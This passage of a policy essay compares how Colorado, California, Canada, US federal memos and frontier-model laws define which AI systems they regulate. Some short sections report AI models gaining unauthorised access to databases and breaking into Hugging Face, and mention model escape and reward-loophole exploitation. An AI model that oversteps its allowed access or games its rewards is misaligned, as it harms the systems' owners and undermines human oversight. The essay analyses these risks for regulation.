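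California's scope is narrower in other ways. The regulations omit insurance and public benefits. They bind only businesses that have annual revenue above about $28 million, handle personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or get more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. Colorado has no size threshold and includes nonprofits. But California gives people more protection once a system is covered. A business must usually let them opt out of ADMT or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Its advance notice must also explain how the system works and what happens to those who opt out.

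### How much influence is more than trivial

The Colorado legislature let the attorney general clarify "materially influence" through presumptions and examples. Businesses asked early on for a higher threshold. In July, CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, objected that counting any factor that is more than de minimis set a much lower threshold than California's. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two alternatives.

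Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its impact on the outcome is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". It does not become de minimis just because other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it is not a "substantial factor", which may be the case if independent factors played a significantly larger role.

Suppose an employer gives interviews 80 per cent of the weight and an automated score 20 per cent. Ana gets 70 in the interview and 90 from the software, which totals 56 + 18 = 74. Ben gets 74 and 60, which totals 59.2 + 12 = 71.2. Ben interviewed better, but Ana gets the job because of the software. Standard 1 would cover the system, since a fifth of the total is not trivial. Under Standard 2, the employer could argue that the score was de minimis because the interview had four times the weight, even though Ben would have been hired without the score.

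Standard 1 fits the Act better. It gives "de minimis" its ordinary meaning, while Standard 2 brings back the phrase "substantial factor", which legislators had just removed. The textual argument for Standard 2 is that the Act separately excludes "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses", which would add little if "de minimis" meant only trivial. But legislators often repeat exclusions to be safe, and this Act excludes spreadsheets twice.

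Both standards presumed that a score, ranking or similar output about a person was a material influence if it was consistent with the outcome and either the decision-maker had reviewed it or someone had used it to screen the data she saw. The employer could try to rebut this presumption under Standard 1 by showing that the decision-maker recorded her judgement before seeing the output. Under Standard 2, it could show that she reviewed other substantial information and had the authority and understanding to decide on that basis, which is close to California's test of human involvement. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI-assisted hiring and employment decisions* (2026) advised employers to expect the rules to cover any AI tool that ranks or scores people, whichever standard the state chose.

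The interim draft of 6 October adopted Standard 2 and kept the presumption. The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business federation, welcomed the choice of standard but objected to the presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued for the Chamber that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A reviewer who independently reaches the same answer as the software triggers the presumption, so an accurate tool triggers it more often.

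The arithmetic supports part of this objection. Suppose a tool recommends 20 of 100 applicants, and a manager who has never seen its recommendations picks 20 at random. On average, she will pick 4 of the applicants it recommended and reject 64 of those it did not, so her decisions will match its output for 68 of the 100 without any influence. Agreement alone is weak evidence of influence. But the presumption also requires that the manager saw the output or that the output screened what she saw, and the employer can rebut the presumption with records that an applicant does not have. Removing only the consistency condition would extend the presumption to decisions that went against the tool. The Chamber wanted to replace that condition with ones about the manager's authority, understanding and independent review.

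The Chamber also wanted the rules to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as "if-then" cut-offs, because such tools have no discretion. This exclusion would bring back the technique test that legislators dropped when they replaced "infers" with "uses computation". German law similarly allows machines to make decisions that involve no discretion, but there a legislature has set the criteria and approved the automation. A private employer chooses its own cut-off, and a rejected applicant may have no way of learning what it was.

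EPIC and two other advocacy groups called the draft a positive step but said companies could use some of its provisions to evade responsibility. At the public hearing on 26 October, EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams made the same complaint, while business groups asked for more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

The attorney general adopted rules on 19 November, though Staney reported on 3 December that they were not yet final. The adopted rules keep the presumption. To rebut it, an employer can show that the person deciding independently reviewed substantial information and had the expertise, the authority and "the time reasonably necessary" to do so. Evidence that the employer departed from the AI's output also helps. In the rules' example, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews each candidate and sees each AI score. The presumption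 applies, but the employer can probably rebut it if it has evidence of the review. The employer cannot rebut the presumption if she hires the top name on a ranked list without considering anything else.

The condition about time improves on the August text because it takes some account of real as well as formal authority. The employer also has to produce the evidence, so the applicant avoids the problem that Uber's drivers faced in Amsterdam.

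### Five hundred applicants

An employer hires in both states and is large enough to be covered by California's regulations. It advertises one job and receives 500 applications, which its software scores and ranks. A manager opens the top 20, sees each applicant's rank, spends 15 minutes on each file, interviews five people and hires one. The other 480 applicants receive a standard rejection without anyone reading their applications.

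| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| **Top 20** | Presumed covered, but the employer can probably rebut this with records of the review | Not covered if the manager meets all three conditions for human involvement |
| **Other 480** | Covered | Probably covered, unless a regulator treats the whole recruitment as one decision |

For the top 20, the manager's five hours of reading matter in both states. Suppose she understands the scores, considers each application and is free to choose anyone. In California she has not been replaced, so the regulations do not apply to her rejection of the other 19. In Colorado the presumption applies to rejections that are consistent with the ranking. If she hired the applicant ranked first, it covers all 19 rejections. If she hired the one ranked fourteenth, she went against the software by rejecting the applicants ranked above him, and that is evidence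 for the employer. With notes of her reasons, the employer has a good chance of rebutting the presumption for every rejection it covers.

The software put Applicant 300, by contrast, below the cut-off, and no human then assessed her. In Colorado, the ranking was more than de minimis under either of the August standards, because it constrained the choice and was the only factor that counted against her. The employer might claim the Act's exclusion for tools that organize information for human review, but no human reviewed her information.

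The presumption applies less clearly to her case. The August draft covered output "used to screen data made available to the decision-maker", which describes what happened to her. The adopted wording that Staney quotes refers to output "reviewed by the Deployer", and an employer might argue that nobody reviewed a rank of 300. It would be strange if this argument succeeded, because it would reward the employer for ignoring her. The deployer is also the whole company, which chose to stop at 20. Even without the presumption, she could rely on the Act's definition, since the ranking plainly affected the outcome.

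If 100 of the 480 lacked a licence that the job required, and the employer rejected everyone without one, the missing licence would explain those rejections better than the ranking does. Consistently applied cut-offs were grounds for rebuttal under the interim draft, so those 100 rejections might not be covered. The other 380 would remain covered.

In California, the answer for applicant 300 depends on what counts as the decision. The employer can say that it made one significant decision, whom to hire, and that a manager was fully involved. Applicant 300 can say that the employer also decided to deny her a job, and that nobody analysed her application before it did so. Her reading is better, because the regulations cover denying employment opportunities as well as providing them, and because the employer's reading would let a company automate any number of rejections by having someone read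 one file at the end. Colorado largely avoids this dispute because its list of ways to affect an outcome includes ranking and constraining.

In California, she may not be able to opt out or appeal even if the rules cover the software. A business that uses ADMT solely to assess applicants' ability to do a job does not have to offer either option if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. She would still receive the advance notice and could ask how the software had processed her information.

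In Colorado she should receive an explanation within 30 days. The August version of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would have required the employer to describe the roles of the software and any human reviewers, and to disclose her score if it was a principal reason for the rejection. She could also ask for a person to reconsider her application. Under the adopted rules, the employer would have 45 days to do this without AI assistance. The employer has to review only the files of people who ask, so the 120 hours needed to review all 480 files, at 15 minutes each, would be a weak basis for claiming that review is not commercially reasonable. If one in twenty people asked, the employer would have 24 files to review, which would take six hours.

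## Government use and procurement rules

A government's rules for its own departments can depend on how an AI system will be used, because someone has usually decided that by the time a department buys it. A housing agency, for example, usually knows at purchase whether the software will sort files or refuse claims. A legislature writing an AI law has to cover employers, landlords and agencies whose plans it does not know. The government is also the customer, so it can use the contract to limit what the software may do.

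When a government agency buys an AI system, the duties fall on the agency, which knows how much authority it will give the system. This weakens one of the better arguments for technique-based definitions, that a developer cannot know how much authority each buyer will give its model. Canada and the United States both regulate their own agencies according to how they use AI, but the American rules first test whether the system uses a covered technique.

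### Canada's test of judgement

Canadian federal departments have had to follow the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* since April 2020. The 2023 text applies to any system used to make an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a client. An administrative decision is one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The directive defines an automated decision system as any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", with examples ranging from rules-based systems and regression to neural networks. In a 2024 review, the Government of Canada proposed deleting the directive's definition of AI because the scope rule did not need it.

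The Government of Canada amended the directive in 2025. Under its current *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers partial automation at any point in the process, so a score, summary or recommendation is enough even if an officer makes the final decision. The directive therefore covers all three columns of the housing benefit grid. The guide also treats launching an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision, and estimating the probability of fraud in a transaction as a covered activity. A Canadian version of DWP's tool for flagging housing benefit claims would probably be in scope because of the flag alone. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, it is only arguable that the flag would be enough.

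The guide excludes systems that automate calculations or apply straightforward criteria set by law, such as a minimum age of 18. A program that works out housing benefit from a statutory formula could therefore fall outside the directive even if it starts and stops payments by itself.

This exclusion depends on whether a program replaces an officer's judgement, not on the technique it uses. Suppose a regulation limits a benefit to tenants whose rent is "reasonable", and officials write a program that rejects any rent above $1,800. The directive covers the program because the $1,800 figure replaces an officer's judgement. If the regulation itself had set the limit at $1,800, the directive would not cover the same code.

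Germany's section 35a uses a similar line to determine which decisions a machine may make alone, while Canada uses it to exempt decisions from the directive's duties. The Canadian position makes sense if the concern is delegated power, since a program that only applies the legislature's rule has been given very little of it. But this assumes that the program applies the rule correctly, which Colorado's benefits system often did not. A department is more likely to find such errors if it must do the testing the directive requires.

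### From a questionnaire to a human decision-maker

A department scores each covered system with an online questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The current version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 75. Questions about data account for 55 of the risk points, and questions about the effects on people account for 52. Questions about the algorithm itself, such as whether it can explain its outputs and whether it keeps learning in use, account for 15, so technique can raise a system's level only slightly.

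If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, it takes 15 per cent off its risk score. The score, as a percentage of 169, then determines the level. In the table below, the descriptions of effects and the approvals follow the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which sets out the amendments proposed that November. The human role is essentially the same in that proposal and in the 2023 directive.

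| Level | Score | Likely effects | Who may decide | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **I** | 0–25% | Little or none, easily reversible, brief | The system, without direct human involvement | Assistant deputy minister |
| **II** | 26–50% | Moderate, likely reversible, short-term | The system, without direct human involvement | Assistant deputy minister |
| **III** | 51–75% | High, difficult to reverse, potentially ongoing | A human makes the final decision | Deputy head of the department |
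| **IV** | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible, perpetual | A human makes the final decision | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

Most authority-based laws assign duties according to how much authority a system has. Canada does this too, but it also uses a system's impact level to limit how much authority a department may give the system.

The housing benefit system has no single level, because the level depends on how the software affects tenants. A trained model that refuses claims or stops payments fits Level III best. A tenant who loses her benefit may fall behind on rent and lose her home, and paying her the missed benefit six months later would not get the home back. Level III requires an official to make the final decision, so only the left-hand column of the grid remains open to the model.

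A model that only sorts the queue could score much lower. The Government of Canada's *Résultats de l'évaluation de l'incidence algorithmique* assesses a machine-learning workload system, apparently for Employment Insurance. The system scored 30 points and was rated Level I under an older version of the questionnaire.

The department answers the questions about its own project, and small differences in its answers can change the impact level. Suppose it gives the model that refuses claims 95 points, or 56 per cent, which is Level III. If it also earns 60 of the 75 mitigation points, through consultation, audit trails and privacy measures, the risk score falls to 80.75, or 48 per cent. The model is then at Level II and may refuse claims without an official's involvement. Audit trails are useful and help lower the score, but they do not make an eviction easier to reverse.

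The Secretariat's rule for unknown answers is harder to defend. It tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know. If the same department could not answer risk questions worth 12 points, its score would fall from 95 to 83, or 49 per cent of the maximum, and the model would again be rated Level II. A department that has not investigated its data could therefore use its software with fewer restrictions than one that has. As a partial check, departments must publish the assessment, repeat it before launch and, from Level II upwards, consult at least one qualified expert. New South Wales also relies on agencies to assess their own systems, under its AI Assessment Framework.

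### Two American tests in sequence

On 3 April 2025 Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued two memoranda on AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) governs how agencies use AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) how they buy it.

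M-25-21 first defines its scope by technique, using the definition of AI from the 2018 defence statute and adding instructions for reading it. These include machine learning and exclude systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". Having few parameters or little training data does not exclude a system. A logistic regression fitted to past claims should therefore count as AI, however ordinary the method, which resolves the problem that the European Commission left open.

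The second test concerns authority. AI is "high-impact", and subject to the main duties, if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to housing. A system can be high-impact even with a human in charge. Like the test in *SCHUFA*, this one depends on how far the decision rests on the output. Neither the Court of Justice nor Vought gives a figure for how much reliance is enough.

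The list of presumptions covers deciding claims for federal benefits, checking continued eligibility and detecting fraud. It helps less than it seems to, because the presumption applies only to AI that already serves as a principal basis for a decision or action. An agency can accept that housing benefit is important and still argue that its officers give the score little weight. It must put that conclusion in writing for its chief AI officer, who can overrule it.

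M-25-22 makes the test less clear by describing high-impact AI as the "primary basis" for a decision, where M-25-21 says "principal basis". If an officer gives equal weight to a risk score and a tenant's payslips, the score can be *a* principal basis without being *the* primary one. The wording in M-25-21 should prevail, because M-25-22 claims only to repeat it.

The two countries would treat versions of the housing benefit system differently, assuming that a federal body ran it:

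| System | Canada's directive | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed rules copied from the statute** | Outside, if applying them needs no judgement | Outside, because people wrote all the rules |
| **Fixed rules that contain officials' own judgements** | Covered | Outside |
| **Trained model that scores claims for an official** | Covered | AI, but high-impact only if the score is a principal basis for a decision or action |
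| **Language-model agent that decides and pays** | Covered | High-impact |

M-25-21 covers only systems that pass both American tests. The second row is the clearest example of what the technique test excludes. A program that refuses every claim above a rent limit chosen by officials can cause the same loss as a trained model, but the agency has none of the memorandum's duties for it. OMB did not explain this exclusion in terms of harm. Even within AI, its own account of risk is wider than the high-impact category, because it includes AI that "merely informs" a decision and AI that silently fails to act.

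For high-impact uses, an agency must test the system before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor results, train the operators and provide suitable human oversight. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. An agency that does not comply must stop using the system.

Agencies can avoid these duties in two ways. First, a chief AI officer may waive a requirement if meeting it would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it each year and publish a summary. These conditions limit the use of waivers, but the same officer is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency. Second, pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies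 them. Canada's directive, by contrast, covers a pilot as soon as its outputs contribute to decisions about real clients, who lose as much if they are refused a benefit during a trial as they would afterwards.

In December 2025, OMB again defined scope by technique in M-26-04, which sets contract requirements for large language models on accuracy and ideological neutrality. The requirements depend on the kind of model an agency buys, regardless of whether the agency uses it to draft a press release or a benefits decision.

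### What the federal inventories count

Most federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs classed 215 of its 367 uses (59 per cent) as high-impact, the largest number of any agency, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*.

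For comparison, the CIO Council's *AI in Action* put the share of uses that could affect people's rights or safety at about 13 per cent across government in the previous inventory. The definitions differ, because M-25-21 merged the earlier "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories into one, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains. FedScoop found that agencies varied substantially in what they disclosed as high-impact in 2025. A department that provides medical care will have more such uses than one that studies the weather. But agencies may also be reading "principal basis" differently, and a count of uses cannot separate the two causes.

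Classifying a use as high-impact also did not guarantee compliance. Before the April 2026 deadline for meeting the minimum practices, MeriTalk reported that the FBI had not completed the required impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, said its inventory was incomplete. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained in FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* that the department's descriptions were ambiguous and gave little indication of who was auditing the systems.

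The inventories also count only AI, so even with better reporting they would not show how many fixed-rule programs decide claims with no official involved. Anyone using them to measure how much authority the US government has delegated to software would miss the kind of system that has held the most authority in European benefits offices.

### Writing authority into a contract

M-25-22 requires contract terms on data and intellectual property, privacy, dependence on a single vendor, compliance with M-25-21, and continued testing. The agency must be able to test the system on data that the vendor cannot see. Canada's 2023 directive requires departments to keep the right to access and test proprietary systems and to let outsiders audit them. Such terms help an agency learn how a system behaves, but they do not by themselves state what it is allowed to do.

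The EU's model contractual clauses for buying AI, revised in March 2025, are voluntary. They come in a full version for high-risk systems and a light version for others, and they turn many of the AI Act's requirements into promises by the supplier. A council can also adapt the light version for a benefits calculator that follows fixed rules. A contract applies to whatever software it describes, so the parties do not have to settle whether that software "infers" anything.

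A contract can go further and state delegated authority directly. For a language-model agent that handles housing benefit, the terms might look like this:

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| **Permitted actions** | Read the tenant's file, ask her for documents, draft a decision and prepare a payment. The agent may not refuse, reduce or stop benefit |
| **Approval steps** | An official approves each new award before the agent sends the letter or the payment instruction |
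| **Spending limits** | $1,500 for one claim and $60,000 in one day |
| **Logs** | Every document read, draft written and payment instructed, with the time and the name of the approving official |

None of these terms depends on technique, and the agency can check most of them against records. The spending limit also caps one kind of loss. If a fault makes the agent pay the wrong people and staff examine the log once every five working days, the agency can lose at most $300,000 before they notice, or $60,000 if they examine it daily.

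A spending limit protects the agency's money, but it doesn't protect a tenant whom the agent wrongly refuses, because a refusal costs nothing. Her protection depends on the limits on the agent's permitted actions and on the approval step. That step gives formal authority to an official, but this may mean little if he approves each draft in a few seconds. The agency could at least detect this from the times in the log.

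A spending limit in a contract does not itself prevent an AI agent from exceeding it. If the agent's account in the payment system can send $1 million, the agency may recover damages from the supplier, but only after the money has gone. The agency should therefore set the same limit in the payment system, so that the system rejects any larger payment. The contract is still useful because it establishes who pays if the supplier changes the settings or finds a way round them.

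### Features that arrive after the purchase

An agency knows the intended use of software best when it signs the contract, but suppliers keep changing the software afterwards. Suppose a housing agency buys an ordinary document program, and an update later adds a panel that summarises each tenant's papers. Officers start reading the summaries instead of the papers. The software now controls what the officers know about a claim, even though nobody at the agency decided to delegate anything.

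M-25-22 deals with this poorly. It excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor, if they are widely available to the public and have substantial uses apart from AI. The document program would probably qualify. Even for products it covers, M-25-22 asks agencies only to "consider" requiring notice of new AI features. It also does not apply to contracts from solicitations issued before 30 September 2025 until the agency renews or extends those contracts.

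M-25-21 could still apply to the summaries, because it covers AI that agencies use as well as AI they set out to buy. If a summary became a principal basis for refusing claims, the agency would have to meet the requirements for high-impact AI, but it might have no contractual right to the information it needed to do so. The Federation of American Scientists has found that agencies and vendors also struggle to tell at which stage of a purchase the risk and impact assessments should happen.

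Canada's rule fits this case better. Under the guide, the directive covers summaries that help officers determine eligibility. An upgrade to a system's analytical capabilities also counts as a modification that can bring an older system under the directive, though the department still has to notice the new panel.

### Who can enforce the rules

Rules for government use of AI mostly make officials answerable to other officials. Vought states that memorandum M-25-21 "does not create rights or obligations for the public". The memorandum calls for agencies to offer human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", and lets them use their existing appeal processes. A tenant could use such an appeal to dispute a refusal, but she could not rely on the memorandum alone to get a court to order an impact assessment that the agency had failed to do.

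Canada's directive is an internal instruction without the legal force of a statute. The Treasury Board can impose consequences on departments and officials that ignore it. Departments must tell clients how to challenge a decision, but the right to challenge comes from other law. The duty to comply falls on the department, as the law firm Osler points out, so a supplier is bound only by its contract.

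The tenant is not a party to that contract either, and normally cannot enforce it. The agency can, but its interests may differ from hers. It has a reason to pursue the supplier when software overpays, because it loses money, but its spending falls when software wrongly refuses claims. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules on Impact Assessment of ADMSs Used by Public Administration* would add outside enforcement, with articles on a supervisory authority and on complaints and legal protection, but these proposed rules do not bind any agency until a legislature adopts them.

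## The case for defining scope by risk or by model capability

Some writers think that technique and delegated authority are both poor proxies for danger. They want legislators to start from the harm they hope to prevent, work out what causes it and define scope by that cause. The cause might be biased records in a housing agency's software. In the most capable language models, it might be information on how to build a weapon, even if nobody has delegated any decisions to the model.

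### Schuett's test for a legal definition

Schuett sets six requirements for a legal definition. It must not be over-inclusive or under-inclusive. It must also be precise enough to settle whether a given system is covered, and people without expert knowledge should be able to understand it. These two requirements come from the EU's principle of legal certainty and the American doctrine against vague laws. As a matter of good drafting, officials should also be able to apply the definition with little effort, and it should survive technical change.

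Existing definitions of AI clearly meet only one of the six requirements, flexibility, since some have lasted for decades. Many are over-inclusive because they cover programs that play games. Some are also under-inclusive. Defining AI as a machine that achieves its goals, for example, excludes a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, although that failure is what makes the car dangerous. The definitions are also vague, because they explain "intelligence" using words such as "goal" that are just as hard to define. Schuett doubts that any definition of AI could meet all six requirements, because the term covers systems with such different risks.

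He would instead name the causes of specific risks, which he sorts into technical approaches (how a system is made), applications (what people use it for) and capabilities (what it can do). A law could therefore still name a technique when that technique causes the risk. In reinforcement learning, for example, a system learns from rewards and may exploit a loophole in how its designers specified them, so a legislature worried about such loopholes has a good reason to name reinforcement learning.

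Schuett also lists making decisions without human involvement as a capability, which is close to delegated authority. But capability and authority do not always go together. A language model may be able to run a payment system that nobody has connected it to, while a crude spreadsheet formula may have the power to stop a tenant's benefit.

Schuett prefers to combine elements, as in a law on facial recognition systems that the police use and that rely on supervised learning. This reduces over-inclusion, but each added condition can only remove systems from the law's scope. Suppose 40 programs assess benefit claims and 25 of them learned from data. A law that applies only to programs with both this use and this technique omits the other 15, even if some of those wrongly refuse claims. By Schuett's own assessment, each kind of element already misses some risky systems when used alone. Legislators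 should therefore add a technique to a list of uses only if they have evidence that the other techniques are safer.

In their 2026 handbook, Cavello and colleagues assume that no single definition of AI is correct and that the right choice depends on what a law is for. They trace most legal definitions to four families, including one built around automated decisions and one around general-purpose models, and warn against treating the four as competing schools.

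The American defence statute of 2018 shows why a definition's purpose matters. Its definition of AI gave the defence department a shared vocabulary for planning and budgets. Congress could offer five broad alternatives because covering a harmless program did little damage. Over-inclusion became a bigger problem when the White House budget office reused the definition to decide which agency systems needed testing.

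### Dangers that need no delegation

A user might ask a language model how to make a pathogen more infectious and get an expert answer. The user decides what to do with it and carries out every step, so nobody has delegated any authority to the model. The model has not made a decision about a person, so Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, and neither Colorado's Act nor Canada's directive covers the exchange. Lowering the amount of authority needed to trigger these rules would not bring the exchange under them, because the model has none.

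California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The last two depend on who controls the model, but expert-level help with a weapon can happen while a human controls everything.

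Some of these dangers have already appeared. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on carrying out SB 53, models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to databases. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of flaws in major operating systems by itself. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how this led the White House, which had opposed AI regulation, to consider reviewing such models before release. The order it issued in June made the review voluntary.

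Mythos worked as an agent, so an authority-based law might have covered some of what it did. But a list of unpatched flaws is just as useful to an attacker who obtained it by asking the model one question at a time.

### Counting operations

A law could define its scope by the dangerous skill itself, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, therefore mostly rely on compute thresholds, which cover models trained with more than a stated number of arithmetic operations. For a model that uses all its parameters (its numerical weights) on every piece of text, a standard estimate is:

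operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Processing one takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Doubling the amount of text doubles the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵.

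The difference matters under the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, according to the Commission guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025). Only the second version of this model would fall under the presumption. The threshold is a proxy for capability, since a provider can argue that its model lacks "high-impact capabilities". Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the provider must prove this and may have to notify the Commission before training ends. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk.

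The European Commission's *General FAQ* uses a much lower figure, 10²³ operations, to help identify which models are general-purpose. The figure applies to models that can generate language, or images or video from text, and the FAQ says it is not an absolute rule. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset takes roughly this much compute. By the formula above, the dataset would have about 17 trillion tokens.

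SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts all the training a developer does on a model. A model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations in initial training and another 3 × 10²⁵ in later reinforcement learning reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and is covered. Most duties apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes. A start-up below that revenue with a model above the threshold must still report critical safety incidents and publish basic information about the model, but does not have to write a full safety framework.

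SB 53's definition of an AI model also requires it to "infer" its outputs, as the EU's definition of an AI system does. This requirement hardly affects which models the law covers, because the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations already excludes hand-written programs.

The table compares these thresholds with later laws and bills. It gives the status of the state bills as of June 2026, when CSIS's analysis ends.

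| Law or bill | Main threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, systemic risk** | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| **California SB 53** | 10²⁶ operations, plus $500 million revenue for most duties | In effect since January 2026 |
| **New York RAISE Act** | Same as California | Signed December 2025, later amended |
| **Massachusetts S. 2630** | Same as California | Bill |
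| **Michigan H.B. 4668** | More than $5 million of compute for the model and $100 million for all the developer's models in a year | Bill |

The law firm ZwillGen is the source for SB 53's start date. Illinois has also approved a frontier law, SB 315, which requires outside evaluation. California and New York considered that requirement but dropped it.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). The office still depends heavily on companies for information. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through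 the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

### What the count misses

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives the main case for this approach. Developers can measure compute before deploying a model, outsiders can verify the figure, and developers can't easily cut compute without losing capability. But the paper calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for risk and recommends it only as a first filter before regulators look more closely. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also considers compute imperfect but ranks it among the best options currently available.

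The compute used to train a model is a poor guide to how the model will be used. Suppose an agency fits a fraud model with 20 weights to 10 million past housing benefit claims, passing through the data 100 times. At six operations per weight for each claim in each pass, training takes about 6 × 20 × 10⁷ × 100 = 1.2 × 10¹¹ operations, or about one 80-trillionth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The model could still cause thousands of tenants to lose their benefit. A compute threshold will never cover such a model, and supporters of these thresholds do not intend them to.

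Small general-purpose models are a more serious problem, because they can have the skills the threshold is meant to detect. In distillation, developers train a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". Epoch AI's *three issues undermining compute based ai policies* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. Policies typically count only the student's own training. At that ratio, the student of a teacher trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would need 6 × 10²⁴, which is below both the Californian and the European thresholds. DistilBERT was tiny by today's standards, so the ratio may not hold for frontier models, but frontier developers now distil models routinely.

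After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its distilled model R1 in January 2025, New York's legislators included a separate, lower threshold for distilled models in an earlier version of the RAISE Act. That threshold would have applied only to distilled models, and CSIS points out that another technique might also produce small, powerful models. The legislators eventually removed the provision.

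Training methods also improve. If the compute needed for a given skill halved every year, a skill that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in four years. Many recent models gain ability by computing for longer when they answer a question, which a count of training operations doesn't include.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that compute is already a poor guide to which models are most dangerous. In May, according to CSIS, Epoch AI's estimates put Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 above 10²⁶ operations. The list did not include Mythos, which had alarmed the White House a month earlier. Epoch may have lacked an estimate for Mythos, and SB 53 depends on the compute a developer actually used. But if outsiders cannot tell whether such a prominent model is above the threshold, compute is harder to verify than supporters of the measure hoped.

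A fixed threshold also comes to cover too many models as computing gets cheaper. CSIS counted about 18 models above 10²⁵ operations in May 2026. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, or roughly 6 to 17 times as many. Most of those models will be well behind the frontier by then, so the threshold can cover more and more ordinary models while missing efficient ones with dangerous skills.

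Both errors are easier to correct if someone can adjust the scope. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, the stricter predecessor of SB 53, partly because he thought focusing on large models could give the public "a false sense of security". An earlier draft of SB 53 let the attorney general change by regulation which developers it covered. Legislators removed that power, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and left the state's technology department to recommend changes each year. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and the legislature would still have to act on them. SB 53 states that smaller models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

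The EU has the better arrangement, because the Commission can designate a small model once there is evidence that it is dangerous. This gives up some of the precision Schuett asks for, since a small developer can't be certain of staying outside the rules. That seems reasonable, because the alternative is to wait for a new statute while the model is already in use.

### Two rules for two problems

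Supporters of authority-based definitions can accept nearly all of this. They reply that rules about models concern what a model could help someone do, while rules about decisions concern what an organisation has let software do to people. The AI Act already has separate rules for the two. According to the European Parliament's summary, the Act regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability.

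When a housing agency uses an agent that runs on a frontier model, the developer and the agency should both have duties, because neither can carry out the other's. The developer should test whether the model can help make a weapon. The agency should tell tenants how the agent decides claims and let them appeal to an official.

SB 53 would do very little for the tenants, while an authority-based law would apply the first time the agent wrongly refused one of them. If the agent wrongly withheld $250 a month from 400,000 tenants for a year, they would lose $1.2 billion. That is more than the Act's threshold for property damage, but ordinary errors in benefit decisions are not among the three kinds of incident that count as catastrophic.

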